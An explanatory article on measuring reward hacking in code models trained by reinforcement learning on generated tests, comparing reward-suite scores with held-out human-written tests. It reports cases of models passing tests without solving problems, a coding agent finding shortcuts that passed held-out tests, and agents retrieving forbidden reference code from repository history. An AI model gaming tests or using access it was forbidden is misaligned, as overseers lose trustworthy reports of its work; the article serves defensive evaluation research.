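# Held-out human-written tests as a check on code models trained with generated tests

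## How code models are trained on tests

A code model is a large language model that writes computer programs. Developers train many such models partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a programming problem, software scores the attempt, and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring attempts more likely. The score usually comes from tests, which run the program and compare its output with the right answer. Models now write many of these tests, so a rising score may mean that the programs are better or only that they fit the tests better. To help distinguish the two, developers hold out a set of human-written tests from training, run the model's programs on them, and compare the results with the training score.

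### The training loop

Researchers call the model being trained the policy. At each training step, the policy receives a new batch of problems and writes several programs for each one. The programs differ because the policy picks each piece of text partly at random. A computer then runs every program on the tests for its problem and converts the results into a number called the reward. The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make programs with above-average rewards more likely and the others less likely.

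No person reads the programs during training because there are too many. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes a run with 16 answers to each of 32 questions per step over 10,400 steps, or more than five million answers, in mathematics and logic as well as code. For the competition programming problems, the reward came from running the code against a fixed suite of tests.

There are other ways to score a program, such as comparing it with a known solution or having a second model evaluate it. *Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 50 papers, recommends execution as the main reward for code generation wherever tests exist, with the other signals only as supplements. The reason is that what matters about a program is what it does when it runs, and two programs can look alike but behave differently.

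### What a test contains

A test consists of an input and the output that a correct program should produce from it. One example problem in *ZeroCoder* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is to group the consecutive duplicates of a list into sublists. Given the input `['a','a','b','b','c']`, a correct program returns `[['a','a'],['b','b'],['c']]`. In Python, this test fits into one `assert` statement, which raises an error if the actual and expected outputs differ. Competition problems more often have the program read its input as text and print its answer. If a problem allows several right answers, the test needs a small checking program instead of a fixed expected output. The pipeline in *PaCoRe* (2026) either has a language model write that checker or skips the problem.

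The reward suite is the set of tests that decide the reward during training. The reward is often all or nothing. In *CWM* (2025), for instance, a program counts as correct only if it gives the expected output for every test input, and the reward is 1 for a correct attempt and −1 for an incorrect one. *PaCoRe* instead bases the reward on the fraction of tests passed, which worked significantly better in its experiments than a pass-or-fail reward.

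### From test results to an update

Suppose the policy writes four programs for the grouping problem:

- The **correct** program starts a new sublist whenever the element changes.
- The **merging** program collects all equal elements into one sublist, wherever in the list they stand.
- The **crashing** program works on any list with something in it, but it reads the first element before checking that there is one.
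- The **dropping** program keeps a single element from each run of duplicates.

Fan and colleagues' trained model wrote both tests in the reward suite. One has the input `['a','a','a','b','b','a','a']` and the expected output `[['a','a','a'],['b','b'],['a','a']]`. The other has an empty list as both input and expected output. The merging and dropping programs fail the first test, and the crashing program fails the second. The all-or-nothing rule gives 1 to a program that passes both tests and 0 to any other, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0, 0.

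A widely used algorithm for turning such rewards into an update is Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which first appeared in *DeepSeekMath* (2024). Older methods train a second model, typically about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO does without it and takes the average reward of the group as the expectation. Each program $i$ gets an advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

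where $r_i$ is the reward of program $i$, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. The standard deviation is the square root of the average squared distance from the mean, as *Klear-Reasoner* (2025) writes it out.

The mean reward for the four programs is 0.25, and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{(0.75^2 + 3 \times 0.25^2)/4} \approx 0.433$. The correct program gets an advantage of $0.75/0.433 \approx +1.73$, and each of the others gets $-0.25/0.433 \approx -0.58$. Every token (a word or fragment of a word) in a program gets that program's advantage, so the algorithm raises the probability of the whole correct program, including its indifferent lines. To keep the change small, GRPO limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a probability, and it adds a penalty as the policy drifts from a reference copy of itself.

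The advantage depends only on how a program's reward compares with the others in its group, so rewards of 1 and −1 would have produced the same four advantages as 1 and 0. If all programs in a group earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem. *RePO* (2025) notes this weakness for tasks that are much too easy or much too hard. Developers commonly filter their problems for this reason. *Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), a training recipe from Amazon, drops the problems that the policy already solves and, in most stages, those it never solves.

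### How a generated test goes wrong

A generated test is one whose input, expected output or both came from a model. The expected output may be wrong, so that the test rejects correct programs, or the test may be right but too easy, so that wrong programs also pass. A correct program that the reward suite rejects is a false negative, and a wrong program that it accepts is a false positive.

If the model that writes the tests overlooks the word "consecutive", it would expect `[['a','a','a','a','a'],['b','b']]` for the long list above. The table shows the advantages that the same four programs would receive if the reward suite contained only this wrong test, only a trivial test, only an ordinary test, or the two discriminating tests from before.

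| Reward suite | Correct | Merging | Crashing | Dropping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discriminating: the long list and the empty list | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 | −0.58 |
| Ordinary: `['a','a','b','b','c']` | +0.58 | +0.58 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| Trivial: `['a']` | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Wrong: the long list, with all the a's in one sublist | −0.58 | +1.73 | −0.58 | −0.58 |

The trivial test is useless but fairly harmless in this group, since all four programs pass and the update is zero. The ordinary test catches the dropping program, but the same update makes two faulty programs more likely, by exactly as much as the correct one. The only program that the wrong test makes more likely is a faulty one, based on the same misreading of the problem as the test. If no program happened to share that mistake, all four would fail and the update would again be zero.

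Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning*, combine both kinds of failure in one expression. Let $p_u$ be the probability that a generated test is correct, $p_{01}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a correct test, and $p_{00}$ the probability that a wrong program passes a wrong test. They assume that a correct program passes every correct test and fails every wrong one. On an average test, a correct program is then ahead of a wrong one by

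$$\mu = p_u(1 - p_{01}) - (1 - p_u)\,p_{00}$$

As tests are added, the probability that the correct program passes more of them than the wrong one approaches 1 only if $\mu$ is positive, in which case it always does. This result applies to scores that count passed tests. It also assumes that the tests are independent, which is a favorable assumption because one misunderstanding of a problem can make a whole batch of tests wrong. Wrong tests do more harm when the reward requires passing every test. With ten independent tests, each correct with probability 0.9, a correct program passes all ten only about 35% of the time.

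Measurements of how often models write correct tests vary widely. On LiveCodeBench, a collection of programming problems for evaluating models, Wang and colleagues found that 20.6% of the tests from Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a small open model, were correct. Fan and colleagues report 84.4% for the same model on the same benchmark. Much of the difference is probably because Fan and colleagues kept only problems that ask for a single function, for which a test is one short line, but the two studies also used different prompts and problem sets.

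Fan and colleagues also measured how well the tests detected faults. They took a reference solution that passed all the official tests and made many copies with small deliberate faults (mutants). On average, each generated test caught 6.2% of the mutants. This figure somewhat overstates the weakness, because a suite of several tests catches more than any single test and some edits may not change the program's behaviour. Still, a model can write mostly correct tests that catch few faults.

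### Why developers use generated tests

Code models are trained with generated tests mainly because human-written ones are in short supply. Writing tests by hand is slow and expensive, and *Klear-CodeTest* (2025) adds that tests collected from the web are also hard to scale up. *Two-Stage Reinforcement Learning for Sound and Adversarial Test Generation in Code LLMs* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) points out that good tests are even rarer, because a test has to be both correct and able to expose a faulty program.

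Sometimes human-written tests exist but developers cannot get them. DeepSeek-AI collected 5,151 problems from Codeforces and 2,504 from AtCoder, two programming contest sites, as data for fine-tuning its model before reinforcement learning. The sites do not publish their original tests, so DeepSeek-AI had an earlier model, DeepSeek-V2.5, write programs that produce test inputs, including large and awkward ones meant to make slow solutions run out of time. DeepSeek-AI then used correct submissions to remove invalid tests and kept sets of tests that exposed flaws in incorrect submissions.

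This filtering addresses both failures but requires programs of known quality. If developers have a trusted solution, they can run it on each generated input and record the result as the expected output, so the model never has to work out an answer. This removes most wrong tests but doesn't by itself remove easy ones. Without a trusted solution, the model must also supply the expected output, which introduces errors. *Robust Code RL via Faulty-Code-Driven Test case Synthesis and Dense Reward Shaping* (2026) treats such errors as inevitable and argues for a reward that tolerates them.

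More hopefully, Wang and colleagues observe that writing a good test can be much easier than solving the problem, since one well-chosen input with a known answer may be enough to expose a faulty program. For the long list above, for example, a person can work out the expected output at a glance without writing any code. If that holds widely, a model could usefully grade programs that it could not reliably write.

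### Why the score can mislead

Tests are probably a harder reward to cheat than a learned judge's score, because running a program gives a definite result that no persuasive comment in the code can change. *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) calls rule-based checks, including test cases, resistant to manipulation, and Chang and colleagues put their coding stage early in the pipeline partly because they consider its reward among the least vulnerable. But the result covers only the inputs that a person or model included in the tests. *DeepSeek-Coder-V2* (2024) had already warned that pass-or-fail feedback is noisy when a problem has few tests with incomplete coverage.

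This noise matters more in training than in a one-off examination. When a fixed set of programs is run through a weak suite, some wrong ones pass and the score is a little too high. In reinforcement learning, the policy also shifts towards whatever passed. The next group therefore contains more of the merging and crashing programs in the row for the ordinary test, and they pass again. The average reward rises, partly because of faults that the suite cannot detect. False negatives make the policy look worse than it is, so the reported score can be too high or too low. Errors shared by the programs and the tests are a particular problem, and they seem more likely when the same model or two closely related models write both.

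The remedy is to keep some human-written tests out of training. These form the held-out suite, and their results never affect an update. At intervals during the run, developers score the same programs on both suites. If 80% of the programs pass the reward suite and 60% pass the held-out suite, the gap is 20 percentage points. How the gap changes during the run is more informative than its size at any one point. If both scores rise together, the policy is earning its reward with programs that also pass tests it could not adapt to. If the reward keeps rising while the held-out score stalls or falls, the extra reward is coming from programs that fail the human-written tests.

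## The gap between test reward and correctness

The gap is the proxy reward (in the simplest case, the share of programs that pass the reward suite) minus the gold score (the share that pass the held-out suite). The two scores must use the same scale. If a run gives a reward of 1 for a pass and −1 for a failure, as *CWM* does, the average reward is 0.28 when 64% of the programs pass, so developers have to convert it back to a pass rate before subtracting. It's also a mistake to subtract a benchmark score from the reward on the training problems, since the benchmark may be harder.

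### Errors that cancel

Suppose for now that the held-out suite judges every program correctly. Let $c$ be the share of programs that are correct, FPR the share of wrong programs that the reward suite accepts, and FNR the share of correct programs that it rejects. The pass rate on the reward suite is

$$p = c(1 - \text{FNR}) + (1 - c)\,\text{FPR}$$

and subtracting $c$ gives

$$\text{gap} = (1 - c)\,\text{FPR} - c\,\text{FNR}$$

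The first term is the share of all programs that are wrong but pass, and the second is the share that are correct but fail. The precision of the reward is the share of passing programs that are correct, $c(1-\text{FNR})/p$.

| Case | $c$ | FPR | FNR | Pass rate | Gap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced errors | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0 | 90% |
| Lenient suite | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.02 | 0.64 | +0.14 | 77% |
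| Stronger policy | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.66 | −0.04 | 95% |

With balanced errors, 5 programs in 100 are wrong but pass, and another 5 are correct but fail. The gap is zero even though a tenth of the rewarded programs are wrong. The stronger policy is tested with a suite that has the same error rates, and its gap is negative only because there are fewer wrong programs to accept and more correct ones to reject. The gap can therefore change while the tests' error rates stay the same.

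The gap can also widen for a harmless reason. Suppose the policy in the first case learns to print its answers in the format the reward suite expects, so the FNR drops from 0.1 to 0.02. The gap rises from 0 to 0.04, but precision also rises slightly, to 91%.

A gap of 0 was misleading in three of the twenty training runs in *hacktrace* (2026). Those runs had collapsed, meaning that no program passed even the visible tests. Another run had a gap of only 0.083, although none of its programs passed the full set of tests. A run with a larger gap, 0.167, solved 38% of the problems.

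Developers should report precision and both raw scores along with the gap. Calculating precision requires each program's results on both suites, because average pass rates don't show how many programs passed both. If half the programs pass each suite, precision is 100% when they are the same half and zero when they are opposite halves.

Some papers use similar terms for other quantities. For example, *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) uses "integrity gap" for the share of passing attempts that a judge considers unearned. That is closer to 1 minus precision than to the gap defined here. In the lenient case, 1 minus precision is 23%, while the gap is 14 points.

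### Overoptimization of reward models

The problem is older than generated tests. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which answer they prefer, and the language model is trained to raise the reward model's score. Past some point, the score keeps rising while the answers get worse. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured this effect and fitted curves to it.

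Doing this with human raters would have required a very large number of comparisons, so the researchers used a fixed reward model with 6 billion parameters as the gold standard and defined its score as the truth. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers. The researchers kept 10% for validation and used the rest to train proxy reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded the gold model's score along the way.

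They optimized against the proxy using best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning. In best-of-n sampling, the policy generates $n$ answers and the one with the highest proxy score is selected, leaving the policy's weights unchanged. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence to measure how far each method shifted the answers from those of the initial policy. This is the average, over the optimized policy's answers, of $\log(\pi(y)/\pi_{\text{init}}(y))$, the log of how many times more likely an answer is than under the initial policy. For best-of-n it equals $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so 1,000 samples correspond to about 6 nats, the unit for natural logarithms.

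With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and the initial policy's gold score set to zero, the fitted curves are

$$R_{\text{bon}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{bon}} - \beta_{\text{bon}}\, d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}} \log d)$$

Here $\alpha$ sets the early gain and $\beta$ sets how quickly further optimization erodes it. Setting the derivatives to zero gives the peaks:

$$\alpha_{\text{bon}} - 2\beta_{\text{bon}}\, d = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \frac{\alpha_{\text{bon}}}{2\beta_{\text{bon}}}$$

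$$\alpha_{\text{RL}} - \beta_{\text{RL}}\log d - \beta_{\text{RL}} = 0 \;\Rightarrow\; d = \exp\!\left(\frac{\alpha_{\text{RL}}}{\beta_{\text{RL}}} - 1\right)$$

With made-up values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$, the gain from best-of-n would peak at $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 150 samples, and would fall back to zero at $d = 4$.

Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve from data up to 1,000 samples, and it still fitted when they extended the experiment to 60,000. The reinforcement learning curve probably fails near the origin, where its slope is infinite. Larger proxies had smaller values of $\beta$, which puts the peak at a higher KL. Policy size made surprisingly little difference. Policies with 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL and had almost the same gap.

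The equations describe only the gold score. Gao and colleagues could not find a satisfactory equation for the proxy score, although it grew roughly in proportion to $d$. If we take the proxy score to be $s\,d$ for some slope $s$, the best-of-n gap is $(s - \alpha)d + \beta d^2$. When $s$ exceeds $\alpha$, the gap grows from the start, long before the gold score peaks. The researchers attribute the first term to noise in the proxy. Some answers score high partly because of that noise, so the gold score keeps rising, but more slowly than the proxy score. They attribute the second term, which eventually lowers the gold score, mainly to answers unlike any that the reward model saw in training.

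One thing that they could not describe cleanly was the effect of the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose that the best attainable gain grows roughly as

$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\; K\}}$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons that trained the proxy and $K$ is the KL budget. While $K$ is small, the gain rises with $\sqrt{K}$, as in the early part of Gao's curves. Once $K$ reaches about $\log M$, the comparisons contain too little information to pick out better answers, and more optimization only risks doing harm. The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the data, which is very slow. Under this formula, doubling the ceiling takes the fourth power of the number of comparisons.

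To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. For their smallest proxy, $\sqrt{\log M}$ accounted for 99.2% of the variation in peak gain, compared with 57.1% for a straight line in $M$. But $\log M$ accounted for 99.0%, so those runs can't distinguish it from $\sqrt{\log M}$, though the square root fit better for the larger proxies. The experiments used best-of-n or reweighted sampled answers and didn't train a policy, so they don't test Gao's reinforcement learning curve.

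### Where the parallel breaks down

The broad pattern may well carry over to a code run, with the reward suite as the proxy and the held-out suite as the gold model. But there are several reasons to doubt that the curves carry over too.

A reward model gives each answer a number, and there is usually some stranger answer with a higher one. An all-or-nothing test suite has only two values. Once a program passes, no other program can beat it, so selecting harder doesn't push towards extremes. This changes the shape of the best-of-n curve. Suppose that the policy keeps writing programs for one problem until one passes or it has made $n$ attempts. The probability of ending with a correct accepted program is

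$$\text{precision} \times \left(1 - (1-p)^n\right)$$

For a problem with the numbers of the lenient case, this is 49% after one attempt and 73% after three. With more attempts it levels off at the precision, 77%, and doesn't fall.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, found a ceiling on the accuracy that repeated attempts could reach on two sets of Python problems. They used the original tests to accept programs and a much larger set of tests to decide which were correct. A smaller share of the accepted programs was correct for weaker models, and for some of these models the ceiling was below what a strong model achieved in one attempt. When the researchers penalized false positives, additional attempts eventually did harm, because easy problems get solved early and later attempts go to hard problems, where a passing program is more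 likely to be wrong. With a penalty for a false positive four times the reward for a correct program, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models compared. The tests used to accept programs were human-written. Stroebl and colleagues leave generated tests as an open question but note that they could make the problem worse.

Resampling leaves the policy alone, so the mix of right and wrong among the accepted programs for a given problem stays the same. Reinforcement learning changes that mix, which is how the gold score can fall even with a pass-or-fail reward. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when this happens. They write $q$ for the share of accepted answers that are wrong, or 1 minus the precision, and assume that the tests never reject a correct answer. Reward then rises while correctness falls over some stretch of training if and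 only if, at some moment,

$$p\,\dot{q} > (1 - q)\,\dot{p}$$

where a dot means the rate of change. The left side is the loss of correct answers as the accepted ones shift towards errors. The right side is the gain from more answers passing. In the lenient case, 64% of the programs pass and 49% both pass and are correct. If the pass rate climbs to 70%, precision can drop from 77% to 70% before that 49% starts to shrink.

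In their simulations, the outcome depended heavily on how many of the accepted answers were wrong at the start. At 10%, correctness rose throughout. At 30% it rose and then fell, and at 50% it fell from the beginning. The task was small and synthetic, so these percentages shouldn't be used as thresholds for code models. But the simulations produced both a steady rise and an immediate decline, whereas Gao's best-of-n curve always rises first as long as both coefficients are positive.

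Moya and colleagues also trained a small language model to replace digits in a sequence, using a check that covered only the last two. Each prompt contained a hint that was correct only in those two digits. After 20 rounds of GRPO, 99.4% of the answers passed the check but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers built the task to be hackable, so it is weak evidence of how often such failures occur. Their more general result is that the training record is identical whether or not the accepted answers contain errors. Logging therefore cannot reveal the errors without outside information about correctness, which a held-out suite is meant to provide.

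The held-out suite is also finite, and this is where the parallel with Gao's experiment is weakest. Gao's gold model was correct by definition and had labelled the data for the proxy. Human-written tests only approximate what the problem asks for, and they have errors of their own. In *EvilGenie* (2025), the coding agent Claude Code found a shortcut in three cases that passed both the visible and the held-out tests without solving the problem in general. Measuring the gap this way counts such programs as correct. Strictly, then, $c$ is the share of programs that pass the held-out suite, and precision is an estimate.

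The amount of preference data, $M$, has no obvious counterpart either. The number of tests resembles it in that counts of passed tests become more reliable as useful tests are added. Xu and colleagues prove that this improvement is exponential, but their proof is for a fixed set of candidate programs, whereas the policy keeps writing new ones during training.

The tests may also change during training. In the systems of Wang and colleagues and of Fan and colleagues, the model that writes the tests trains alongside the policy, so the proxy reward at step 500 comes from different tests than the reward at step 100. If the pass rate falls, the programs may have got worse or the tests may have got stricter. Developers can distinguish these causes by saving copies of the policy during the run and scoring them all on one frozen set of generated tests.

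Generating new tests during training might also help. Gao and colleagues calculate that retraining the reward model $k$ times during training would add $\beta_{\text{RL}}\, d \log k$ to the final gold score, assuming that the coefficients stay the same and the distances are additive. It is unknown whether new generated tests would have a similar effect, and the calculation does not address errors that every new version shares.

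### Constant, widening and falling

A gap at a single checkpoint could have been there before training began. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, a theoretical paper without new training runs, therefore suggests also reporting the baseline-corrected gap

$$g(\pi) - g(\pi_0)$$

where $g$ is the signed gap, $\pi$ the current policy and $\pi_0$ the policy before training. The table shows three possible outcomes from the same starting point. To keep the arithmetic simple, it assumes no false negatives, so that precision is the gold score divided by the proxy reward.

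| Checkpoint | Proxy reward | Gold score | Gap | Corrected gap | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0 | 83% |
| Constant gap | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0 | 88% |
| Widening gap, gold still rising | 0.80 | 0.56 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 70% |
| Falling gold | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 | 50% |

A constant gap is usually the least worrying. Wahi gives the example of a proxy that equals the true reward plus a fixed amount, which ranks all outputs correctly, so optimizing it does no harm. Something close to this can happen when the reward is the fraction of tests passed. In *X-Coder* (2026), 5.27% of the generated tests had wrong expected outputs, but all eight programs in a group were run on the same tests. GRPO subtracts the group's average reward, which removes an error that shifts all eight rewards equally but not one that affects some solutions more than others.

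A pass-or-fail reward can't give every program the same bonus, because a correct program that already earns 1 can't earn more. A constant gap therefore means that several changes have offset one another. In the table, the share of wrong programs that pass rises from 20% to 33% while the gap stays at 0.10. The remaining mistakes may be subtler, or the policy may be learning what the tests miss, and the gap alone isn't enough to tell which.

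If the gap between proxy reward and gold score widens while the gold score rises, training is still producing better programs, but part of the extra reward doesn't reflect greater correctness. Gao's curves show this stage before the gold score peaks, and noise alone can cause it. Overoptimization occurs only when the gold score falls while the proxy reward rises, and only then is there a case that the developer should have stopped earlier. If both scores fall, the run has some other problem.

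These situations can produce the same corrected gap. A value of 0.14 could also come from a proxy reward of 0.70 and a gold score of 0.46, which would mean the policy had got worse. Wahi therefore recommends always reporting both raw scores.

He also bounds how far the gap can move for a given KL. For pass-or-fail scores, the bound is $2\sqrt{\text{KL}/2}$. At 0.005 nats, the gap can have moved by at most 10 points, but by 2 nats the bound allows any change, so it would be useful only very early in a run.

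Accuracy can also start to fall early in training. *Better Call Reward* (2026) describes a GRPO run on legal questions in which the proxy reward rose from −0.350 at step 15 to −0.088 at step 45 while accuracy fell from 0.50 to 0.33. These accuracies were measured on 84 held-out questions and each has a standard error of about 5 points, so the early drop alone is at most suggestive. But by the end of the run, accuracy on a larger set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before training.

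### Whether a fitted curve exists for generated tests

Targeted searches of the preprint literature found no curve like Gao's for generated-test rewards. Developers therefore have no values of $\alpha$ and $\beta$ for the peak formulas, and no good reason to assume that the formulas apply.

The closest result comes from *SpecBench* (2026), a benchmark for coding agents on long tasks. Nearly all the models did well on the visible tests, but the weaker ones did much worse on the held-out tests. The gap was smaller for models with greater general ability, but even the strongest still had one. *SpecBench* compares finished models, so it doesn't show how the gap changes as one model trains.

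A general curve may be hard to find. In *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025), a model with 2.8 billion parameters was badly overoptimized at KL values that did not cause collapse in models with 1 and 6.9 billion parameters. If that is typical, a curve from one model may not transfer to another, even with the same training method. *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws* (2026) argues against expecting scaling laws in arbitrary environments. In its experiments in two video-game environments, the average score did not extrapolate to larger runs, though a chess-style rating did.

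It may be easier to predict what kind of failure a flawed reward will cause than when the true score will peak. In *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, Arunkumar, Gandhudi and Gangadharan (2026) built a non-code task with an exactly computable true reward, weakened the scorer in seven ways, and trained against each version. With one overly generous scorer, the proxy reward ended at 0.940 while the true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667 on 96 held-out episodes. They report that the type of failure could be predicted before training from the sign of the gap between the proxy and true rewards, the scorer's selection errors, and a short pilot run measuring how often the reward hit its maximum. They did not try this on code, where they regard the checks as exact. Generated tests can't be assumed to be exact, but the same audit would take little effort to run on a reward suite whenever some human-written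 tests are available.

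## Which human-written tests to withhold, and how well they measure correctness

Developers can hold back extra tests for the problems the policy trains on, hold back whole problems from the same source, or use a separate benchmark. A low score means something different in each case. How far developers can trust the score also depends on how good the human-written tests are.

### What to withhold

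Withholding extra tests for the training problems gives the most direct measurement. The policy has had the same practice on a problem whichever suite scores its program, so any difference between the two results must come from the tests. In *SpecBench*'s task of building an SQL database, for example, the visible tests check features such as joining tables and grouping rows one at a time, and the held-out tests combine them in a single query. The specification requires these combinations, and a reference program passes both suites, so a fully compliant program should too. *Countdown-Code* (2026) similarly splits the tests for ordinary programming problems, with up to three visible per problem and the rest hidden.

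If developers withhold whole problems, the policy is tested on tasks it never trained on. A low score may mean that the reward suite accepted wrong programs during training, or that the policy learned solutions that don't carry over to new problems. Contest problems have dates, which help developers keep training and test problems apart. Li, Choi and colleagues (2022), in *Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode*, trained only on material published by 14 July 2021, validated on problems from roughly the next two months, and tested on later ones.

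Testing on a separate benchmark changes the difficulty and style of the problems as well as the tests. In *Themis*, Ye, Liu and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter code model on 10,000 problems from KodCode, a synthetic dataset. The reward quickly approached 1, but the score on LiveCodeBench rose only from 15.9% to 16.4%. The researchers attribute this to false positives. When they filtered out problems that were easy or had too few tests, the benchmark score reached 17.5%. Since they applied both filters at once, it's hard to tell how much of the weak result was due to lenient tests and how much to easy problems.

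Developers need the extra tests to measure the gap on the programs that earned the reward. They can measure a similar gap on withheld problems by generating a suite for those too and running both suites on the policy's attempts. If the gap widens only on the training problems, the policy has probably learned the quirks of particular suites. If it also widens on withheld problems, the policy has probably learned a more general habit, such as never checking for empty input.

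### What "never trains on" has to exclude

Tests can influence a model's training even if their results never enter the reward. Under a strict definition, a suite is held out only if the data, problems, prompts, rewards, settings and choice of final checkpoint would all have been the same without it. Developers can break this rule in several ways without noticing.

Suppose developers drop every training problem on which the generated and human-written tests disagree about some program. This probably improves the training data, but the remaining problems start with no gap between results on the two sets of tests. The gap measured on them therefore understates how often the generated tests are wrong on other problems.

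Calibrating the reward has the same effect, whether developers tune the number of tests that a program must pass or discard generated tests that contradict the human-written ones. Even a handful of labelled problems used this way, such as the ten in Fan and colleagues' ZeroCoder, should count as training data. Developers should take any labelled programs they need for calibration from problems that they don't use to measure the gap.

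Developers may also try ten settings and keep the run with the best held-out score. This favours runs that happen to do well on those particular tests, even though the tests never contributed to a weight update. He, Choi and colleagues (2025) kept selection and evaluation separate in *HARDTESTGEN*. They picked each run's best checkpoint by its validation reward, then evaluated it on LiveCodeBench, whose problems they had removed from their own dataset.

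Prompts can also reveal test cases. A contest problem usually comes with a few worked examples, and datasets often store these alongside the hidden tests. A held-out suite should exclude them, because a policy can write a program that just returns the listed answers. The same problem arises if the policy sees which held-out tests it failed and then gets a second attempt.

Agents that work in a software repository can also find the original solution in it. *AuraForge* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examined 5,174 runs in which the prompt forbade retrieving the original implementation. Agents retrieved it in 16% of the runs, mostly from the repository's version history. Hiding only the commits with the reference code didn't stop them, so *AuraForge* deleted the whole history from its training tasks. It also adds the security tests only after the agent has finished, in a fresh environment.

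Leaks through pretraining are probably the hardest to prevent, because the tests or solutions may already be in the data. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 real issues from open-source Python projects. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about each task for up to 15 turns. Each model could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some tasks. In another case, the tests required a parameter called `edit_only` that the description did not ask for, and GPT-5.2 recalled it from the project's release notes.

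A program that the policy recalls from memory may well be correct, in which case it rightly passes the held-out suite. But the score no longer predicts how the policy would do on new problems. A policy can also use memory to pass a badly written test that nobody could pass from the description alone.

### A design with three suites

Many of these leaks arise because developers need human-written tests for more than one purpose. A practical solution is to divide the tests into suites before training and use each suite for only one purpose.

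| Suite | Problems covered | When developers run it | What the results may decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward suite | All | At every training step | Weight updates |
| Held-out suite | All | At intervals | Whether to investigate or stop |
| Sealed suite | A random sample | Once, after the final checkpoint is chosen | Nothing about this policy |

The sealed suite is necessary because the held-out suite doesn't stay strictly held out. If developers stop a run when its held-out score falls, they have used those tests to help choose the final policy, and checking the score repeatedly makes a lucky result more likely. The sealed suite gives one estimate that didn't influence any choice. If developers don't like the result and resume training, they need a new sealed suite.

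Related tests belong in the same suite. Li and colleagues made additional tests by slightly changing existing inputs, for example by increasing or decreasing a number. If the original goes into the held-out suite and the altered copy goes into the reward suite, the policy has in effect trained on both.

Randomly dividing one pool of tests tends to leave the same gaps in both halves. The three shortcuts in *EvilGenie* that passed both the visible and held-out tests did so because the tests for a LiveCodeBench problem were poorly distributed. It would be better to have different people write the held-out tests without seeing the visible ones.

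For contest problems, the contest site's own judge could serve as the held-out test suite. He et al. submitted programs to Codeforces for official verdicts and found this far too slow for computing rewards during training, but a final check needs far fewer verdicts.

### Errors in human-written tests

He and colleagues report that 60% of the programs that pass the tests in APPS, a large collection of programming problems, are wrong. In CodeContests, the dataset built for AlphaCode, they report that 46% of passing programs are correct but too slow. These figures seem to come from a manual check by Li and colleagues, who randomly picked 50 problems from each dataset that their 1-billion-parameter model had solved and examined one passing program for each problem. The table gives their results.

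| Dataset | Tests per problem | Wrong | Wrong or too slow |
|---|---|---|---|
| APPS | 21.0 | 60% | 70% |
| HumanEval | 7.8 | 30% | not measured |
| CodeContests, before adding tests | 12.4 | 62% | 88% |
| CodeContests, final version | 203.7 | 4% | 46% |

The 46% therefore includes the 4% that were wrong, so only about 42% were correct but slow. With 50 programs, the 60% for APPS has a standard error of about 7 points. The model also had up to 10,000 attempts at each APPS problem and a million at each CodeContests problem, so wrong programs had many chances to pass the tests. These percentages correspond to 1 minus precision for a weak model sampled many times, and a stronger policy would probably have lower percentages on the same tests.

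The CodeContests rows are perhaps more important. The tests collected from the web accepted wrong programs for 62% of the sampled problems when used alone. Codeforces cuts off the display of any test longer than about 400 characters, so the collection was missing many large inputs. Li and colleagues then generated tests by altering existing inputs, kept those on which 30 correct solutions agreed, and removed problems that still had too few tests. That share fell to 4%. According to *VeriContest* (2026), LeetCode also keeps its hidden tests private, so a "human-written" suite from a contest site may include only a small part of the tests written for a problem.

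Tests from software repositories often have the opposite fault and reject correct programs. OpenAI audited 138 problems in SWE-bench Verified that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them. In 35.5%, the tests required a particular implementation, and in 18.8% they checked for behaviour that the description did not mention. One test file imports a function named `get_annotation`, so any solution that doesn't happen to use that name fails before any test runs.

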